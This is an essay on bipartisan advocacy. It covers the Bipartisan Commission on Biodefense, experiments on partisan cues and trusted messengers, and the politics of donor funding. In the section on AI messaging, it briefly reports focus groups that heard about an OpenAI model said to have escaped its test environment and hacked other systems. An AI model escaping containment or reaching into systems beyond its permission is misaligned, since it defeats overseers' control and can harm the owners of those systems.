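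Fitzpatrick, the last House Republican to vote against condemning a carbon tax, then lost his seat, which he had won by 13 points in 2024 (WHYY's *Blue wave in Bucks* (2026)). His Democratic opponent, Bob Harvie, attacked him for failing to stand up to Trump, especially on tariffs and gas prices (Associated Press' *Democrat Bob Harvie wins election to U.S. House* (2026)). Three other Republican incumbents in Pennsylvania lost the same night (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Democrats win 4 GOP-held House districts as Pa. incumbents fall* (2026)). Most of the Republicans whom a solar industry group had targeted for opposing clean energy also lost (Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy's enemies in Congress*). Because supporters and opponents of clean energy both lost, it is hard to tell from these results how much either position hurt a candidate.

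### Why former officials couldn't reassure sitting ones

Baker and Shultz could support a carbon tax because no primary voter could punish them. This let them put a detailed proposal before the public, defend it as conservative and take criticism that a sitting senator would avoid. But it also meant that their coming to no harm was very weak evidence that a senator could safely follow them. Ros-Lehtinen's vote was weak evidence for the same reason, since she was leaving Congress.

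Prison reformers had better evidence about the political risk. When Trump worried about the First Step Act, Republican governors told him about similar laws they had passed, and they could say from experience how the risk had turned out. Supporters of a carbon tax had no governor of a conservative state who could do this, and their few allies in the House mostly came from districts where moderation helped. The most persuasive evidence would have been several Republicans from safe seats who had voted for the tax and then beaten primary challengers.

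Inglis, best known as the congressman who lost his seat after speaking up about climate, went on to found republicEn, a group that promotes free-market climate policy to conservatives. Conservatives have reason to believe he is sincere because his position was not politically convenient, but his defeat also gives any politician among them a reason not to follow his example.

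## How does the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recruit and use its members?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recruits people who have held high office. Specialists and a small staff help prepare its proposals, and the members' standing helps secure hearings and meetings for them. James Baker and George Shultz's carbon tax campaign also depended on former officials, but the Commission asks much less of sitting politicians because a national biodefense strategy doesn't raise gasoline prices as a carbon tax would. The Commission has had some success in getting the government to write plans, but much less in getting it to carry them out.

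The commission began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense and took its present name after mid-2019. Private donors fund it, and it has no official powers. It studies how well the country could cope with biological attacks, laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. The commission's 2024 report, *The National Blueprint for Biodefense*, counts 15 federal departments and nine independent agencies with some responsibility for biodefense, and at least 31 congressional committees oversee part of that work, so people who understand those committees are useful to the commission.

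### Commissioners, advisers and staff

The panel began with six members. Tom Ridge, a Republican who had been governor of Pennsylvania and the first secretary of homeland security, chaired it with Joe Lieberman, a former senator from Connecticut. The others were Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate; Donna Shalala, Bill Clinton's health secretary; Jim Greenwood, a Republican former congressman; and Kenneth Wainstein, George W. Bush's homeland security adviser.

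Lieberman was an awkward representative of the Democrats. He was their vice-presidential candidate in 2000, but he lost his party's Senate primary in 2006, won reelection as an independent and endorsed the Republican John McCain for president in 2008. HSToday still called him an independent in 2021. Daschle and Shalala were probably better placed to reassure Democrats. Shalala took over as co-chair after Lieberman died in March 2024, so the commission now has one co-chair from each party.

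The Republican commissioners have a similar problem. Like Baker and Shultz, they have more standing with the Republican Party of the past than with today's. Ridge endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and Fred Upton of Michigan, who joined the Commission after leaving Congress, voted to impeach Donald Trump in 2021.

Several commissioners dealt with the panel as members of Congress before joining it. According to a list of achievements from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019), Susan Brooks, an Indiana Republican, met Wainstein in February 2016 to discuss possible legislation. She and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had cited the panel the month before in a letter seeking support for a bill. Upton, who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited it that March in an article on the Zika virus. The Atlantic Council's *Anna Eshoo Joins Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*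 (2025) also describes Eshoo's earlier work with Upton and Brooks on health laws.

Recruiting this way brings in people who know the subject and already get along. It also means the Commission rarely has to change anyone's mind, whereas Right on Crime's best-known signatories had changed their minds about prisons. In September 2025, five of the nine commissioners were Republicans or had risen under Republican presidents, and the other four were Democrats or had risen under Democratic presidents.

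Ex officio members are expert advisers who sit alongside the commissioners but are not commissioners. The first seven included William Karesh, a wildlife veterinarian; Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's infectious disease laboratory; Lewis Libby, Dick Cheney's former chief of staff; and Yonah Alexander, a terrorism scholar. Libby worked at the Hudson Institute and Alexander ran the Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies. These were the panel's two institutional sponsors, so some of the seats may have served to involve the sponsors as well as to supply expertise.

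The House Armed Services Committee's *Outside Views on Biodefense for the Department of Defense* (2016), the record of a hearing that February, shows how the two kinds of member worked together. Wainstein spoke first, on the threat and the need for White House leadership. Parker then explained how an Army site at Dugway, Utah, had followed its own protocols and still sent live anthrax to other laboratories, because scientists did not fully understand how to kill the spores. Wainstein answered the chairman's question about intelligence, and Parker answered a question about hackers stealing genetic data.

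The staff provide most of the continuity. The founding co-directors, Asha George and Ellen Carlin, had both worked for the House Committee on Homeland Security, so they knew how a recommendation becomes a bill. George still runs the Commission. Its 2024 report lists only five staff members, including Patricia de la Sota, who had been there from the beginning.

### From Hudson to the Atlantic Council

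For its first decade, the Commission's fiscal sponsor was the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, which received and managed money for the Commission because it had no legal status of its own. In September 2025 the Commission moved to the Atlantic Council, a centrist foreign policy think tank, and joined a center named after Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two Republican presidents. George stayed on as director, according to the Atlantic Council (2025), and Open Philanthropy remained a donor.

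Shalala said the council's global network made it the ideal home for the Commission, which wants to work more abroad. The announcement doesn't explain why the Commission left Hudson. Having a conservative sponsor may have made the Commission easier for Republicans to trust, but it evidently didn't put off Democrats such as Daschle and Shalala, who joined while Hudson was the sponsor.

The Commission has continued to meet and publish regularly since the move. It held a public meeting in December 2025 on medical supply chains and stockpiles, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *Twisted sisters*, and another at the University of Michigan in April 2026 (Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026)). In May it published *Promote the Antidote* (2026), a plan for reducing the risk from toxins. It held a meeting on artificial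 intelligence and biological threats in June and has also published a brief calling AI the next major technology priority for biodefense.

The Atlantic Council calls the commission the only bipartisan body of former senior policymakers dedicated to biodefense. However, *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (Friedrichs, Morrison et al., 2026) presents the recommendations of another bipartisan group, a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

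### How one recommendation became a national strategy

The Commission's best-known success is the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018. The idea took about four years to get from the panel's first meetings to the White House.

1. In 2014 and 2015 the panel held four public meetings in Washington, where officials and outside experts described what was wrong with the country's defenses.
2. On October 28, 2015, it published a report with 33 recommendations. The third called for a single national strategy, prepared under the vice president, to replace a collection of separate directives.
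3. Lieberman and Ridge testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee that same day and to its House counterpart the next week. In December they met Vice President Biden, together with the Senate committee's Republican chairman, Ron Johnson, and its senior Democrat, Tom Carper.
4. In May 2016 Johnson's committee approved a National Biodefense Strategy Act. The bill had reached the Senate's calendar by the end of August, according to ProPublica.
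5. Congress then put a similar requirement into the annual defense authorization act, which President Obama signed on December 23, 2016.
6. The Trump administration published the strategy on September 18, 2018.

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2018) welcomed the strategy that day, saying it had recommended it. The Hill's *Congress needs to act now to prevent another biodisaster like anthrax, Zika* had already credited the panel with the idea behind the 2016 law, but one of the article's two authors was Carlin, the panel's co-director.

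The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had been asking for such a strategy since March 2011. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) mentions in a footnote that the panel "also recommended" one. In November 2016, Obama's science advisers sent him proposals that Lieberman described as the same as the panel's or consistent with them. Ebola's arrival in the United States in 2014 and the spread of Zika in 2016 also gave Congress new reasons to act.

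Still, GAO had asked for more than four years without getting a law, and Congress passed one within 14 months of the panel's report. The Senate committee opened its work on the subject with a hearing on the panel's findings, which Johnson described at a later hearing as the first of two (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2016). The panel probably helped turn a familiar recommendation into a bill, and it may have brought the strategy forward by a year or more. It is much less likely that the panel was necessary for there to be a strategy at all.

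Congress assigned four departments to write the strategy, and Trump put the health secretary in charge of coordinating the work. The Commission had wanted different leadership, and has argued ever since that one department cannot give orders to another.

Some of the panel's other claims are weaker. It lists among its achievements that the 2016 budget doubled the government's fund for buying vaccines and treatments against biological weapons. But Obama sent Congress his request for that budget in February 2015, eight months before the panel's report. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) also claimed that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan adopted some of the Commission's recommendations, but did not specify which.

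### In and out of government

Several members have held government posts since joining, or came to the Commission straight from one.

| Member | Earlier position | Role at the Commission | Later position in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donna Shalala | Clinton's health secretary | Founding member, now co-chair | Member of the House, 2019–2021 |
| Kenneth Wainstein | George W. Bush's homeland security adviser | Founding member, who left and came back | Head of intelligence at the Department of Homeland Security under Biden |
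| Lisa Monaco | Obama's homeland security adviser | Member in 2019 | Deputy attorney general under Biden |
| Gerald Parker | Army laboratory commander | Founding ex officio member | Head of biosecurity on Trump's National Security Council, 2025 |
| Raj Panjabi | Biden's White House biodefense director | Ex officio member, then commissioner from 2026 | None since joining |

The Commission fills vacancies as members come and go. *Statement for the Record* (George, 2019) listed Monaco as a member but not Shalala, who had just entered Congress. By March 2021, Shalala had returned and Monaco had left. Wainstein was a commissioner that spring, had left by 2024, and was back by 2025.

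The Commission doesn't deserve credit for these careers. Monaco and Wainstein had already advised presidents on homeland security before they joined, and their later jobs covered far more than biodefense. The Trump White House hired Parker even though he had worked alongside prominent Democrats for a decade. He left that summer. His long military and scientific record probably counted for more than his seat on the Commission, but the seat evidently didn't disqualify him.

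Membership may help former officials stay informed between jobs, and it gives the Commission contacts when they return to government. Panjabi said in an announcement from the Atlantic Council (2026) that he had found the Commission's work "incredibly helpful" in the White House, though he was accepting a seat on it and had reason to praise it. Guests can also become useful contacts. Ron Klain, who had coordinated Obama's response to Ebola, told the panel in 2017 that an epidemic was the most likely cause of a catastrophe during Trump's presidency. He became Biden's chief of staff in 2021. But Biden kept biodefense in the National Security Council, although the Commission would have preferred that he give it to Vice President Kamala Harris.

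The Commission trains very few new people. Its published staff lists show little evidence of this beyond the promotion of two junior employees, Robert Bradley and John O'Brien, from associate to principal between 2021 and 2024. ClearPath, by contrast, finds conservatives with a few years' experience and pays them to work in congressional offices. Someone at that career stage who wants to work in biodefense has little to offer a body of former cabinet secretaries, except as one of its handful of employees.

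### Three items completed out of 87

Critics of commissions like this one complain that former officials write reports that the government praises and then ignores. The Commission's own figures give them plenty of support. It had broken its 33 recommendations into 87 action items and said in 2015 that the government could carry them all out within five years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) found that the government had:

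- completed 3;
- taken some action on 56;
- done nothing about 22;
- acted on the other 6 only as emergency measures against COVID-19.

A rating of "some action" could mean very little. The Commission had wanted governors, mayors and company leaders to sit on a White House biodefense council. The health department instead held one meeting with outside groups and invited written comments, which counted as partial action. The 2018 strategy also earned only a partial rating, because its implementation plan gave nobody specific tasks or deadlines. Yet in the same report's introduction, the Commission described its own influence more generously, saying the White House had "implemented" the recommendation for a strategy.

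The strategy did little to prepare the country for the pandemic. In February 2020 GAO found that agency officials were unsure who would make decisions under it, especially about moving money between agencies. The first full review of federal biodefense programs missed its June 2019 deadline and reached the White House in December 2020, when COVID-19 had been spreading for most of a year.

According to The Republic of Agora (2026), every administration since 1996 has published a plan or strategy for biological threats, but none has been able to carry one out in full. The Commission's 2024 report names four earlier national commissions whose warnings had not been enough. It offers 36 recommendations and 185 action items, more than twice as many action items as before. A list that long gives officials little idea where to start and makes it easy to claim some progress.

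The Commission has spent a decade following up on its recommendations, whereas most commissions publish a report and disband. In 2021 it launched a public tracker of its recommendations, HSToday reported, and it has since proposed congressional hearings on all 36 current recommendations. It has also changed its advice when presidents rejected it. After Obama and Trump both declined to put the vice president permanently in charge of biodefense, the Commission proposed a deputy national security adviser for biodefense in 2021, under the vice president's supervision. By 2024 it wanted Congress to make the national security adviser responsible by law, with a deputy to do the daily work.

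Efforts to track biodefense spending offer some evidence that persistence helps. In 2015 the panel asked for a single account of what the government spends on biodefense. Congress requested one in 2019 and made the analysis a permanent requirement in the defense act for 2021. The White House budget office published the results in 2022 and 2023. Others may have wanted the same thing, but the panel could keep asking for it because it did not disband in 2015.

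Defenders can also say that a private group cannot make the government act, so a low completion rate reflects more on presidents and Congress than on the Commission. That is fair, but the Commission sometimes makes stronger claims for its recommendations. Its 2024 report states that COVID-19 would not have been so deadly if the government had promptly adopted the 33 recommendations. The Commission took a sounder position in 2021, when it wrote that "we will never know" what difference full implementation of the 2018 strategy would have made.

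The Commission's follow-up has achieved least on its first recommendation, White House leadership. Obama dropped a senior health and biodefense post after the 2009 flu pandemic, then created a new directorate after Ebola. Trump closed the directorate, and Biden brought it back. The Commission can explain to each new president why this cycle is dangerous, but it has convening power and hardly any mobilized power, so no organized group of voters will object if he ignores the advice. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) again urged Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity.

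## Do people listen more to experts from their own political side?

The biodefense commission pairs Republicans with Democrats, and Right on Crime recruited famous conservatives, because both expected people to trust their own side. Experiments show that voters often do. But in prison reform, vouching by trusted conservatives also had to get politicians to change their votes and stick to the new position when other conservatives attacked it. The evidence that it did comes mostly from case histories.

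### Party labels on a welfare plan

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students made-up newspaper reports about state welfare plans. In one version, a generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added housing, day care and college tuition. A harsh plan paid $250 a month and stopped after 18 months. Some students read only the details. Others also read which party supported the plan, and Cohen chose labels that went against type. The students rated each plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor):

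| Students | Plan | No party named | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Generous | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans support it) |
| Liberals | Harsh | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats support it) |
| Conservatives | Generous | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans support it) |
| Conservatives | Harsh | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats support it) |

The labels reversed both groups' preferences. Liberals who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as those who knew little. The students also denied that their party had swayed them. In a related experiment, they said the plan's details influenced their opinion strongly (5.71 out of 7) and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican influenced it weakly (3.25).

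These effects are very large, but the table is based on 54 liberals and 28 conservatives, all students whom Cohen had selected for their strong views. He also expected labels to matter less on issues such as abortion, where people already know what their values imply. In the experiments with liberals, the reports said that 95 percent of the party's House members were in favor. David Keene had no comparable party support when he questioned conservative orthodoxy on prisons. Cohen's experiment shows what happens once a party has adopted a position, whereas identity vouching is supposed to start the process that leads a party to adopt one.

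Later research mostly supports the basic finding. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two real reforms in Finland and found that voters' views on welfare shifted after their preferred parties changed the system. Liberals and conservatives also seem to move toward their party's stance about equally, according to Dolan (2026), who examined dozens of issues in *Conservatives' more rigid thinking styles*.

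Cohen's stronger result, that a plan's content stopped mattering once people knew which party backed it, looks less secure. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes experiments in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow party cues. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference.

### Experts who seem to share your values

Cohen tested the influence of parties, while *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) tested the influence of individual experts. The experiment involved 1,538 American adults and a proposal to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that is the leading cause of cervical cancer. Vaccination against hepatitis B, which also spreads through sex, had not caused a fight like the one over HPV vaccination, and national coverage was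 above 90 percent, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*.

The researchers invented several male experts and used their appearance and the titles of their publications to suggest their values. For example, an expert in a suit seemed to favor authority and free markets, while one with a beard and a denim shirt seemed to favor equality. Participants read arguments for and against the vaccine attributed to these experts.

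When the traditional-looking expert criticized the vaccine and the egalitarian-looking one defended it, people who shared one expert's values moved further apart from those who shared the other's. *Fixing the Communications Failures* (Kahan 2010) reports that the division disappeared when the researchers swapped the arguments. This is the best experimental support for vouching, because only the speaker of each argument changed. It also shows that a trusted expert can just as easily turn an audience against a vaccine.

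The experiment took place soon after the vaccine was introduced, when many people had probably not settled on a view. It also measured participants' values rather than their party membership, and none of them had to defend a new opinion to friends or voters.

Shared values may not be the only reason such speakers persuade. In Cohen's first experiment, students on both political sides rated a plan higher when its supporters seemed to be departing from their party's usual position. Plans with Republican support received an average rating of 4.94 when generous and 3.70 when harsh.

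Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, found something similar in a survey experiment on correcting false claims about climate science. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's interest, did the most to persuade people that scientists agree about climate change. They worked better than corrections from scientists, regardless of the listener's politics, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

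If Democrats also find a Republican more convincing on climate, group loyalty can't be the whole explanation. In *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science* (2018), an article for the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republican statements supporting climate science persuade people because they are rare and may be risky for the speaker. If so, each Republican who speaks up makes the next one a little less surprising. Keene's early doubts about prisons would have been persuasive in this way, but conservative calls for prison reform were no longer unusual by the time Jeb Bush signed Right on Crime's statement.

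This result has been hard to reproduce. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. A correction that cited the scientific consensus and was backed by the listener's own party worked no better than an ordinary correction. One backed by the other party seemed less credible. Comparing a partisan correction with an ordinary one is a harder test than comparing it with no correction, and I expect some of messengers' apparent influence to disappear whenever researchers use a comparison like this.

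### Seven more Republicans in a hundred

In 2019, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale tested trusted messengers on climate change in a field experiment. For a month they showed online videos in randomly chosen ZIP codes in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. The Journalist's Resource describes the four speakers: the evangelical climate scholar Katharine Hayhoe, a retired Air Force general, the former congressman Bob Inglis, and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank. An advertising company aimed the videos at conservatives whose views on climate fell in the middle of the range, according to Grist. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of whom had received the ads.

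Among Republicans who had received the ads, 40 percent said global warming was happening, compared with 33 percent of those who had not. The other 60 percent of those who had received the ads said no or that they didn't know. The share who thought warming would harm future generations was also higher among those who had received the ads, at 41 percent compared with 25 percent.

The survey included 540 Republicans. If half of them received the ads, a difference of seven points amounts to about 19 people. By a simple calculation, chance could produce a gap of about eight points. The 16-point difference is much harder to explain by chance.

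The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the speakers, because the comparison group saw no ads. A liberal activist presenting the same facts seven times in a month might have moved some Republicans too. Belief in global warming was higher among Democrats who received the ads (93 percent, compared with 87 percent among those who didn't), although the researchers had designed the videos for Republicans.

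*Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed the data and reproduced the seven-point result. It also reported that the ads backfired among white and middle-aged people, which would be a problem for anyone trying to reach Republicans. In the tenth of the sample predicted to react worst, belief was 45 points lower among people who received the ads than among those who didn't.

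That figure is probably much too large. The researchers drew each sample so that the same person could appear several times, and only then split it into groups for training and testing their model. By a rough calculation, more than half of the people in a typical test group were also in the training group. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, the estimated effect among white respondents is about minus one point, which is no clear effect in either direction.

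A much larger experiment gives less reason for optimism about elite endorsements. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 climate messages on 31,324 Americans and measured actions such as donating or writing to a representative. One message described support from nonpartisan experts and from both parties, including a White House ceremony with Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mitch McConnell. It was not among the most effective. The best message, about what people can achieve together and how good it feels, raised public advocacy by 10 points.

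Most of the messages did little for Republicans. One exception, a question about whether America's natural treasures should stay pure and sacred, raised Republicans' financial support for climate action by seven points without a famous endorser. But a ceremony with Biden and Harris is poorly suited to reassuring Republicans, so the experiment is better evidence about bipartisan endorsements than about a conservative vouching to other conservatives.

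People can also accept a fact without changing which policies they support. *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected* reports two experiments in which people read false statements by President Trump and, in some cases, corrections. The corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate but did not change their policy preferences. Cohen's party labels did change support for a policy, so a party's position may influence policy preferences even when a well-presented fact does not.

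### Messengers on AI

Researchers have tested the content of messages about AI more than who delivers them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compared message themes in a sample of 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested quotations from prominent people but removed their names. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but not the speaker's party.

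The most relevant evidence comes from focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, held by the research firm Engagious in July and August 2026. In the first round, participants heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This suggests that speaking against one's own interest is not enough to persuade both groups, although conservatives may have doubted that the warnings really went against the executives' interests.

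For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not account for the whole change. Both rounds were focus groups, which can't measure how common a reaction is, and neither tested a conservative politician or a pastor as the messenger.

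Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a required "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So advocates may not need to convince conservatives that AI could be catastrophic before asking them to support such rules.

### Legislators, and attacks from their own side

None of these experiments involved legislators, who risk far more by changing their minds than survey participants do. The main evidence that vouching changes politicians' positions is Dagan and Teles's interviews with conservatives who had come to support prison reform. Heather Schoenfeld, who reviewed their book for the Washington Monthly, wrote that her own research in Florida suggested the new conservative position had spread unevenly across states.

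Cohen's experiments are another reason to be cautious about interviews, because his students could not tell, or would not say, what had influenced them. A politician may likewise credit the evidence when he was following his allies. Grover Norquist openly said that he had listened because the idea came from Keene, which makes his account more believable.

Votes are better evidence than recollections, but they are hard to interpret. Trump's endorsement probably helped the First Step Act, for example, but police groups had endorsed it too, so it is hard to separate their effects. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of state legislators, found broad support for AI policy in both parties early on, when legislators had no established party cues to follow. The study combined a survey with case studies, so it can't isolate how much the lack of cues contributed to that support.

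There is even less evidence on whether a change of mind survives an attack from the person's own political side. Goldberg's team did not learn how long the effect of its ads lasted. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether any effect had lasted.

Two experiments come closer to testing an attack. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief with an AI chatbot. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent. Most of the effect remained, but a chatbot has no standing in a party to lose. Ma and Miles (2025) found that people were less willing to support a hypothetical trade agreement if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it.

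Neither experiment tested what happens when trusted conservatives disagree, so the evidence on that comes from cases such as James Dobson's attack on Richard Cizik and Tom Cotton's attack on the First Step Act. Researchers could test it on AI policy by having one respected conservative endorse a proposal and another denounce it as a liberal idea, then asking the same people about it again a month later.

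## Does it matter who pays for advocacy across party lines?

A donor's identity seems to matter less than what other people would lose under the policy and whether the advocates held their views before they were funded. For years, liberal and centrist foundations paid conservatives to promote prison reform, with little visible harm. In climate and AI policy, critics have treated similar grants as a sign that the advocates were working for someone else.

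### Four kinds of donor

Advocates can most easily defend taking money from a donor on their own political side. Tim Dunn, the oilman who paid for Marc Levin's post at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, was a Republican donor whom nobody could mistake for a liberal. Dagan and Teles report that the billionaire B. Wayne Hughes financed a successful campaign to reform California's three-strikes law after Charles Colson impressed him in a meeting. Jay Faison similarly funded clean energy advocacy, on a much larger scale. But such donors were rare, and conservative money for prison reform was still scarce when outside foundations began funding it.

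The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, paid for advocacy by Levin and Pat Nolan. It also organized and financed many of Jerry Madden's speaking trips, in states where Pew and its partners were advising officials. Legislators there could hear about the Texas reforms from Madden, a Texas Republican, and get a plan for their own state from analysts, with Pew paying for both.

In the late 2000s the Public Welfare Foundation, which was openly liberal, made grants to the Texas foundation and to Justice Fellowship, the policy arm of Colson's ministry. Seema Gajwani, who ran its criminal justice program, told Dagan and Teles that the conservatives used different words, "which is what we want them to do." She didn't object to arguments about cost or accountability if they led to fewer people in prison.

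Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and that worried about AI catastrophe years before most people did.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $200,000 to the American Conservative Union's foundation, where Nolan by then led a criminal justice center. The money let him hire an assistant and pay for social media work. Open Philanthropy's *American Conservative Union Foundation* describes the funder's reasons for the grant and its doubts. The funder worried that Nolan might spend too much time on mens rea reform, which concerns how far prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. The conservative base liked this cause, but Open Philanthropy thought it would do little to reduce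 imprisonment. Open Philanthropy also disagreed with the American Conservative Union on other issues.

Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway and kept renewing it. Its *American Conservative Union Foundation Center for Criminal Justice Reform* describes a $206,000 renewal to keep the center's staff at the same level through 2017. Further grants in 2018, 2019 and 2021 brought the total to $993,000.

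The center's other backers included the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan. The initiative announced its support on Facebook and praised the center's "conservative principles", according to TheBlaze's *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative adds conservative group as partner on criminal justice reform* (2017). So a conservative organization could openly take money from Silicon Valley and still help pass the First Step Act a year later.

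### Why the money became a problem in climate policy

Dagan and Teles credit the prison funders with restraint. The funders chose organizations already doing the work. Dunn had started the Texas program before Pew supported it, and ALEC, the conservative legislators' group, had begun moving toward reform before it received Pew's money. The funders let their grantees make the arguments and conservatives take the credit. They neither hid nor advertised the grants.

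Colson and Nolan had also formed their views through their time in prison, long before these foundations offered them anything, so it was hard to argue that someone had bought their opinions.

Climate campaigners had less protection. The foundations behind the evangelical climate campaign of 2006 had sought religious allies to help pass a bill. Capital Research Center later attacked New America, the think tank that published Bean and Teles's study of that campaign. The center reported that New America had received more than $170 million from liberal foundations between 1999 and 2018, about $7.7 million of it from George Soros, and described the study as a plan to divide evangelicals from the Republican Party.

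But New America published Dagan and Teles's prison study in the same series, and the Hewlett Foundation paid for the project. The two studies also share an author. A foundation that supports work across party lines therefore paid for some of the best evidence that such work can succeed. This is a reason to treat Dagan and Teles's praise of outside funders with some caution.

Pew had paid for advocates of both carbon limits and prison reform, so the two causes differed more in their policies than in their donors. Carbon limits threatened industries that Republicans protect, so those industries' allies had a reason to find out who was paying the advocates. Few powerful Republicans had a similar reason to investigate prison reform while crime was low.

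Later coverage of criminal justice grants supports this explanation. After crime had become a partisan issue again, Fox News examined $130 million in such grants from Open Philanthropy, most of which went to progressive groups. One recipient was the Free Migration Project, whose director had called for abolishing the federal immigration enforcement agency. The article also mentioned the grants to the Conservative Union, though it put them at only $612,000. Nolan's work had nothing to do with abolishing immigration enforcement, but a donor with many causes can expose one grantee to criticism meant for another.

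ClearPath shows that a group can survive taking climate money from such foundations. Hewlett, which had also funded the evangelical campaign, gave ClearPath $1 million in January 2025, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClearPath*. The Mott Foundation's *General Purposes* records another $500,000 for 2026.

Arnold Ventures, which InfluenceWatch calls left-leaning, gave $1 million to ClearPath's lobbying arm, the ClearPath Action Fund, between 2019 and 2021. Arnold gave the money for general operations, but it could have covered more than a year of the fund's lobbying, which cost $630,000 in 2019. Arnold gave ClearPath's charity another $2 million over the same period.

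ClearPath doesn't seem to have lost access to Republican offices because of these grants. Its founder, a Republican, gave it far more money than any of these foundations did, and its proposals pose little threat to coal or oil companies. Either fact might explain its success.

### Vaccine makers and the biodefense commission

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's donors present a commercial conflict of interest more than a partisan one. Its *Sponsors / Donors* page, from its years at the Hudson Institute, listed Open Philanthropy and Bavarian Nordic as current donors. Bavarian Nordic makes a smallpox vaccine that the government buys for its stockpile. Past donors include Emergent, SIGA and Elusys, which have all sold the government products against anthrax or smallpox.

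The commission has asked the government to spend more on such products, and counted a bigger budget for them among its achievements. This doesn't show that the companies influenced it, since a panel worried about biological attacks would probably want more vaccines whoever paid for its meetings. But the donor list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much the commission depended on the companies.

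Open Philanthropy's contribution is easier to measure. HSToday reported that a $5.2 million grant, Open Philanthropy's fifth to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, brought its total support above $13 million. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense general support* reports another $4.6 million over two years, for a total of at least $17.6 million.

### What happens when people learn who paid

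Experiments suggest that naming donors can weaken a group's message, though usually only slightly. In the best-documented one, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016, *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*) showed 2,020 people recruited online a political attack ad against a fictional state senator. The versions of the ad differed only in the disclaimer at the end. One listed the sponsoring group's biggest donors, including a man who had given $3 million and a corporation that had given $2.7 million. Another stated that the group did not disclose its donors, and a third gave only the group's name.

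The ad lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale, whatever the disclaimer said. Participants rated the group lowest when they saw who its donors were, but the two versions that kept the donors secret scored only slightly higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Erickson kept somewhat more support when the ad named the donors than when it admitted keeping them secret. Concealing its donors therefore did the group little harm, even when it admitted doing so.

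Two earlier studies found clearer effects. In one from 2013, described in Reuters' *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective*, voters seemed to discount a group's ad when they knew more about the financial interests behind it. In the other, from 2015, disclosure removed the advantage that ads from unknown groups had over candidates' own ads.

The particular donor also matters. Lesenyie, in *Reading the Fine Print*, varied the funding disclosure in an ad for a ballot measure and found that people mostly based their support on how credible they thought the donor was. Some donors gave through campaign committees with reassuring names, which misled some participants.

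Policy staff may react to an organization's name before they learn anything about its money. Science 2.0's *Are Think Tanks More Credible to Government Employees?* describes a study that tested how officials respond to a report's source. Officials found a report from the Fraser Institute, a free-market Canadian think tank, much more credible when they thought an academic had written it. They found an economist's study less credible when the researchers attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank on the left.

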